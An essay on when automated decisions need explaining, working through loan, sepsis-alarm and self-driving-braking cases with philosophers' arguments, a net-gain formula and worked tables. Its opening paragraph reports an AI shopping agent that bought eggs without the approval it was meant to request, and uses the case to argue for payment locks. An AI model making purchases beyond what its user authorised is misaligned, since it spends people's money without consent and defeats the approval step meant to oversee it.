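Someone has to decide beforehand which actions count as irreversible. An email is quick and easy to send, but nobody can take it back once the recipient has read it. Relying on the agent to pause for approval is also risky. OpenAI's Operator was supposed to ask before significant or irreversible actions, but Desai and Riedl cite a *Washington Post* reporter for whom it bought a dozen eggs without asking, for $31.43 including delivery. A payment system that released money only after the user approved the purchase would have stopped the order whatever the agent did.

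## Weighing explanation against performance for a particular system

A payment lock like this protects the user's money without an explanation. Some philosophers argue that proven performance can protect people in the same way, so that a hospital or bank needn't understand a model that demonstrably works. Their opponents reply that good results aren't enough, or that an opaque model's results are worse than its accuracy suggests.

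### Trusting what works

As Buijsman recounts, the philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should prefer the more accurate system even if nobody can explain it. A less accurate one misses more diseases and sends more healthy people for needless tests. Doctors have often relied on treatments they could not explain, and prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Plausible explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the disease from returning, until clinical trials disproved it.

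London wants developers to specify a model's exact task, compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure what happens to patients, and keep checking it afterwards. He doesn't think doctors should trust a model just because it did well on old data. In his view, the pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a low risk correctly predicted who would die under the care that hospitals already provided, and the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needs care. But someone has to notice that these are different tasks, and a trial might reveal this only after the hospital has sent some asthma patients home.

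Maya Krishnan argued more generally in 2020 that people are justified in relying on a system's output if the system is reliable. She also argued that people can detect discrimination by comparing results between groups, and that someone who disagrees with the model needs to know only which factors it considered. Buijsman doubts the last point because, in experiments, showing people how much each factor mattered has done little to improve their decisions.

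These arguments are strongest for the braking car, because its manufacturer can test the brakes thousands of times and nobody could use an explanation. They also apply to the sepsis alarm if a trial shows that more patients survive with it. They are weakest for the loan, because a refused borrower can't tell from the system's high average accuracy whether the bank has confused him with someone of the same name.

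### Whether critics hold machines to a higher standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018) that critics who compare opaque models with human officials overestimate how well officials can explain their decisions. They quote a researcher who says that a human credit checker is more likely to approve a loan for a well-groomed young applicant than for a dishevelled one. The checker would be unlikely to give appearance as the reason, and might not know that it was. Zerilli and colleagues still favour a right to an explanation, but one that resembles the short, practical reasons people give each other. They argue that demanding an account of a model's inner workings sets a standard that no human decision-maker meets.

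In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill restates the double standard charge as an argument with two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from AI than from people.

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters 2022) disputes the claim that human and AI decision-making are equally opaque. It starts with experiments that seem to support that claim. Researchers asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. But when they later chose between the same faces again, they tended to pick the one they had defended. In a similar experiment on political opinions, the change in opinion was still present a week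 later, especially among people who had given reasons.

Peters concludes that people who state a reason tend to hold themselves to it, partly because others criticise them if they don't. A loan officer who says she refused an applicant for his late payments will find it awkward to approve the next applicant with the same record. An explanation added to a model has no such effect on the model. If the explanation wrongly gives late payments as the reason, the model will keep using whatever factors it used before.

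This is a real difference, but it doesn't help the first applicant, whose stated reason may have been false. Peters also acknowledges that he knows of no experiment comparing how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions. An organisation can supply some of the missing commitment by publishing the reasons its model is supposed to follow and withdrawing the model if tests show that it doesn't follow them.

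Even if people and models were equally opaque, there would be reasons to hold a model to a higher standard. At a bank with fifty loan officers, an applicant who meets with one officer's prejudice may do better with another. If the bank uses one model, a fault in it affects every applicant to whom the fault applies. People can also test a model in ways they can't test an official. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, likewise argue that some situations justify a higher standard for algorithms.

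Brożek and colleagues suspect that the demand for transparency comes partly from psychology. People automatically interpret each other's behaviour in terms of beliefs and wishes, which makes human decisions look more transparent than they are. People also dislike surprises, although algorithms are useful partly because they find things people wouldn't expect. This may explain why people feel uneasy about opaque models, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to ask for explanations.

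The objection that AI is held to a double standard is most convincing for the car, because a driver who brakes hard for a shadow can't explain it beforehand either. On the ward, a nurse with a bad feeling about a patient can't always say why, and a good doctor still comes. For the loan, the comparison leaves out the bank's option of replacing an opaque model with a points table, which is more transparent than both the model and the loan officer.

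### Understanding the rules one lives under

In 2022, Kate Vredenburgh argued for a right to explanation on grounds that don't depend on comparing people with machines. As Buijsman summarises it, her argument rests on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy". They need to understand the rules that govern them to pursue their goals and to hold someone to account for mistakes or unfair treatment. Buijsman thinks an organisation can satisfy part of this interest by publishing a system's aims, error rates and appeal procedures. Publishing these wouldn't help someone whose own case went wrong in a system that works well overall.

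Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, takes a stricter position and would allow fully automated decisions only with interpretable models, because explanations added to other models are too unreliable a basis for overturning an unfair decision. He would also ban organisations from automating predictions of what people will do, such as whether they will repay a car loan, because such predictions disregard people's ability to act otherwise. Yet his example of an interpretable model is a decision tree for credit scoring, so it is unclear how far he would take this ban. A complete ban would return loan decisions to officers who may be influenced by irrelevant details such as a borrower's haircut.

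The borrower has a strong interest in understanding the rules, because he can plan around a debt limit if he knows it. A patient with sepsis can't plan, and her main interest is surviving. The driver can use a general account of what triggers the brakes. None of them needs an explanation at the moment of decision for planning. Rules published in advance and reasons given afterwards work just as well, provided someone can still correct the decision.

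### When an accurate model makes decisions worse

Defenders of opacity care about results, and Buijsman argues that a model's accuracy determines those only if no person intervenes between its output and the decision. Besides the examples of recruiters and hotel reviews, he cites a study of 758 management consultants. Those who used GPT-4 did 40% better than the others at inventing products but 23% worse at solving business problems, for which the model lacked context. On the business problems, consultants briefly trained to use GPT-4 did worse than those who used it without training.

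Explanations may reduce this risk in some settings. In another study he describes, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave answers either with or without explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and continued to rely on it just as much after its accuracy fell. This result is a reason to test explanations on a particular system, but they may not help there, since they have helped little in most other experiments.

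Buijsman gives two examples of keeping an opaque model separate from the decision that someone may need to explain. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, an AI system replaced one of the two radiologists who normally read each image. If either the AI or the remaining radiologist flagged an image as suspicious, the woman went for further tests. The programme detected more cancers with less work. The second example is a health insurer whose model pays clear claims automatically and passes the rest to an employee, who decides without AI assistance and can therefore explain every rejection.

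These arrangements work because only one of the two kinds of decision needs an explanation. Nobody asks an insurer for reasons when it pays a claim. The arrangements don't suit a self-driving car, which can't refer a difficult decision about a pedestrian to someone else. Buijsman also accepts that if an opaque system still produces better results after all the problems with human oversight are counted, the results give no reason to reject it.

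### Justifying a decision without explaining it

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, want to replace the demand for explanation with a demand for justification. They illustrate the difference with a man who gives blood because he suspects he has an infection and wants a free test. His motive explains what he did but doesn't justify it, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting other patients at risk.

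Babic and colleagues apply the distinction to a hypothetical queue for donor kidneys, in which an algorithm puts 50 older White patients in poor health ahead of 50 younger Black patients in good health. A list of the factors that influenced one patient's position wouldn't settle whether the queue was fair. The hospital has to defend how it distributes benefits and harms, or how it reached that distribution. Babic and colleagues think people should do this moral reasoning instead of automating it. They conclude that an opaque model can be trustworthy if it is reliable and someone can justify its use.

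Their rule on timing is useful in practice. Nobody should expect a justification for each trade an algorithm makes on a stock exchange. A person denied scarce medical care should get one, and people in cases between these extremes could apply for one. Having to justify a decision exposes it to criticism and gives the organisation a chance to reconsider.

Another of their examples shows the weakness of the proposal. A simple, transparent algorithm allocates organs sensibly, except that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Babic and colleagues use this to show that understanding a system doesn't necessarily make people trust it. But people can object to the rule only because they can see it. If the model were opaque, the hospital might sincerely justify its allocation by medical need, and nobody would think to compare patients by the colour of their cars.

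A justification is therefore necessary for the loan but not sufficient. The bank has to defend using debt as a criterion, and the borrower also has to know that the bank applied it to his own debts. The nurse has little use for a justification of the alarm system when she needs to know whether this alarm is right. Justification matters most for the car, because the manufacturer has to defend a setting that makes the car more likely to brake for pedestrians but also for shadows.

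### Five questions to ask in order

None of these arguments settles the choice for every system. Someone who has to choose can ask the following questions:

1. **Does the law require that a person can understand or override the decision before it takes effect?** If so, the organisation has to make that possible or not use the system, whatever it would cost in accuracy.
2. **Can a person act in time?** If the time budget is negative, a real-time explanation can't help. The organisation should first see whether it can delay the decision or give the information earlier.
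3. **Can someone undo the harm?** If a wrong decision is easy to reverse, a prompt correction afterwards may be enough. If it isn't, a check beforehand is worth much more.
4. **Can testing beforehand replace understanding?** This requires tests under realistic conditions and a way to find out which outputs were wrong.
5. **Is the record good enough for a review?** If not, the organisation must improve it before relying on after-the-fact explanations.

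Even an excellent record of a system's decisions only documents harm after it happens, so the organisation shouldn't use the system if nobody can intervene in time to stop the harm, the harm would be permanent, and testing can't establish that the system is safe.

| Question | Loan | Sepsis alarm | Braking car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty at the time? | In the EU, from December 2027 | In the EU, from August 2028 if the device is high-risk | Hardly any |
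| Time to act? | Yes, if the letter can wait | Yes, if the nurse arrives quickly | No |
| Can someone undo the harm? | Mostly, with a new decision | Not if the patient dies | Not if someone is hurt |
| Can testing replace understanding? | Partly, as refused applicants' repayments are unknown | Yes, with a trial on patients | Yes, in conditions the tests cover |
| What must the record contain? | Data, score, reasons and the officer's check | Readings, alarm, staff actions and times | Sensor data, with a copy outside the manufacturer's control |

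### Adding up gains and losses

If the answers leave a choice, a simple sum helps to show whether requiring a real-time explanation would reduce errors. Assume for now that every error does equal harm:

$$\text{net gain} = p\,c - \bigl[(1-p)\,o + x + d\bigr]$$

Here $p$ is the error rate of the most accurate model, and $c$ is the share of its errors that people catch because of the explanation. The drawbacks of explanation are $o$, the share of correct decisions that people overturn because of it; $x$, the extra error rate of a model that people can understand; and $d$, the harm from delay, expressed as an equivalent share of errors.

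In this invented example, people overturn 0.5% of right decisions, and an interpretable model adds 0.5 percentage points of error. An added explanation leaves the model unchanged, so $x$ is zero. All results are in percentage points, before any harm from delay:

| Situation | Gain | Loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model, 5% errors, 20% caught | 1.00 | 0.975 | +0.025 |
| Interpretable model, 5% errors, 10% caught | 0.50 | 0.975 | −0.475 |
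| Added explanation, 5% errors, 10% caught | 0.50 | 0.475 | +0.025 |
| Interpretable model, 1% errors, 20% caught | 0.20 | 0.995 | −0.795 |

In the first row, the explanation prevents 25 errors per 100,000 decisions. Delay would cancel this benefit if it did as much harm as one error in every 4,000 decisions. If people catch only 10% of the errors, requiring an interpretable model causes 475 more errors. People would have to catch 19.5% to break even, or 99.5% when the best model is wrong in only 1% of cases.

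The calculation slightly understates the interpretable model's performance, because people would catch some of its extra errors too. Counting those catches raises the first result to about 0.13 points and leaves the second at about −0.42. An advantage of only 25 errors in 100,000 is also too small to base a decision on, since no experiment with a few thousand cases could detect it.

An explanation can even reduce the share of the model's errors that people catch, as it did for the loan officers in the earlier example.

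Treating all errors as equal can change whether an explanation seems worth having. Suppose a bank shows its officers an added explanation for each of 100,000 refusals, of which 5% are wrong. If the officers catch 20% of the wrong ones, 1,000 more people get loans that they repay, and the bank earns €500,000 at €500 each. If they also overturn 0.5% of the right refusals, 475 people get loans that they don't repay, which costs the bank €2.375 million at €5,000 each. The explanation is clearly worth having if the aim is to reduce errors, since there are 525 fewer, but it loses the bank almost €1.9 million. The bank will be tempted to judge it by the money, although the 1,000 applicants would prefer to count errors.

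Rights should not be weighed against performance. If the law requires a person to look at a case before Uber blocks a driver's account, Uber can't skip the review because it would lower accuracy by half a percentage point.

The sum also omits the value of contesting a decision later. A refused applicant may know something that neither the model nor the officer could have known, and his complaint can reveal a fault that affects thousands of others. A good after-the-fact explanation gives the organisation this benefit even when a real-time one would do harm.

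### The loan

The bank should use an interpretable model, let it approve clear cases automatically, and have an officer check each refusal before the letter goes out. The officer should look mainly for wrong data and missing information, which she can recognise without being better than the model at predicting defaults. Checking 200 refusals a day at eleven minutes each would take about five officers.

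The main reasons for choosing a points table are that the bank must explain its refusals accurately and that it can't fully test any model on people it never lent to. The officer, the applicant and a court can all check the same calculation. The errors the officer might catch aren't enough to justify the choice, because the results of experiments with human reviewers are discouraging.

A large accuracy gap on the bank's own loans would change the choice. Suppose a fair test, including a sample of applicants whom the bank would normally refuse, showed that the bank could use an opaque model to lend to 3,000 more people per 100,000 without more defaults. It would be hard to justify refusing those people because a simpler model is easier to explain. The bank should then use the opaque model, confirm the reasons for each refusal by rerunning the model with changed data, and save the results.

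### The sepsis alarm

The hospital can use an opaque model if a trial shows that patients do better with it than with ordinary care. The nurse still needs a short real-time explanation, mainly to help her examine the patient rather than the model. The screen could show the readings behind the alarm, mark any that look unreliable and suggest a test that would show whether the alarm is right. She shouldn't have to read the explanation before calling for help.

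Missing a case of sepsis does far more harm than responding to a false alarm. Suppose 200 of 1,000 alarms are real, and the explanation leads nurses to dismiss 300 more false alarms but also five more real ones. The explanation prevents 295 errors overall, but patients are worse off if missing one case does as much harm as responding to more than 60 false alarms.

If a trial found such a result, the hospital should remove the explanation and keep the alarm. Nurses would then follow a fixed routine for every alarm, such as repeating the readings and calling a doctor, and the hospital would store the readings for later review. If the trial showed no benefit from the alarm itself, a better explanation wouldn't justify keeping it.

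### The braking car

The manufacturer should use the model that performs best in tests and leave out the real-time explanation. The driver has no time to catch any of the model's errors, so $c$ is zero and even a small loss of accuracy makes the car more dangerous. She needs a clear handbook and, after a crash, a record that doesn't depend on the manufacturer's goodwill. The manufacturer should also publish its reasons for how readily the car brakes, because a more sensitive setting protects pedestrians but puts people in vehicles behind at some risk.

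Tests can cover only the situations that someone thought of or happened to encounter. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's self-driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed down on the highway. Once people had seen this, they could easily guess the cause from the moon's shape and colour, without an explanation from the model. A manufacturer that can't test automatic braking in some conditions, such as heavy snow, should switch it off in those conditions and tell the driver beforehand.

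The choice would be different if the driver had more time to act on an explanation. If a car slows gradually because its software has mistaken the moon for a traffic light, she may have several seconds. A small picture of a traffic light on the display would show her why the car was slowing, and she could look up, see the moon and press the accelerator.
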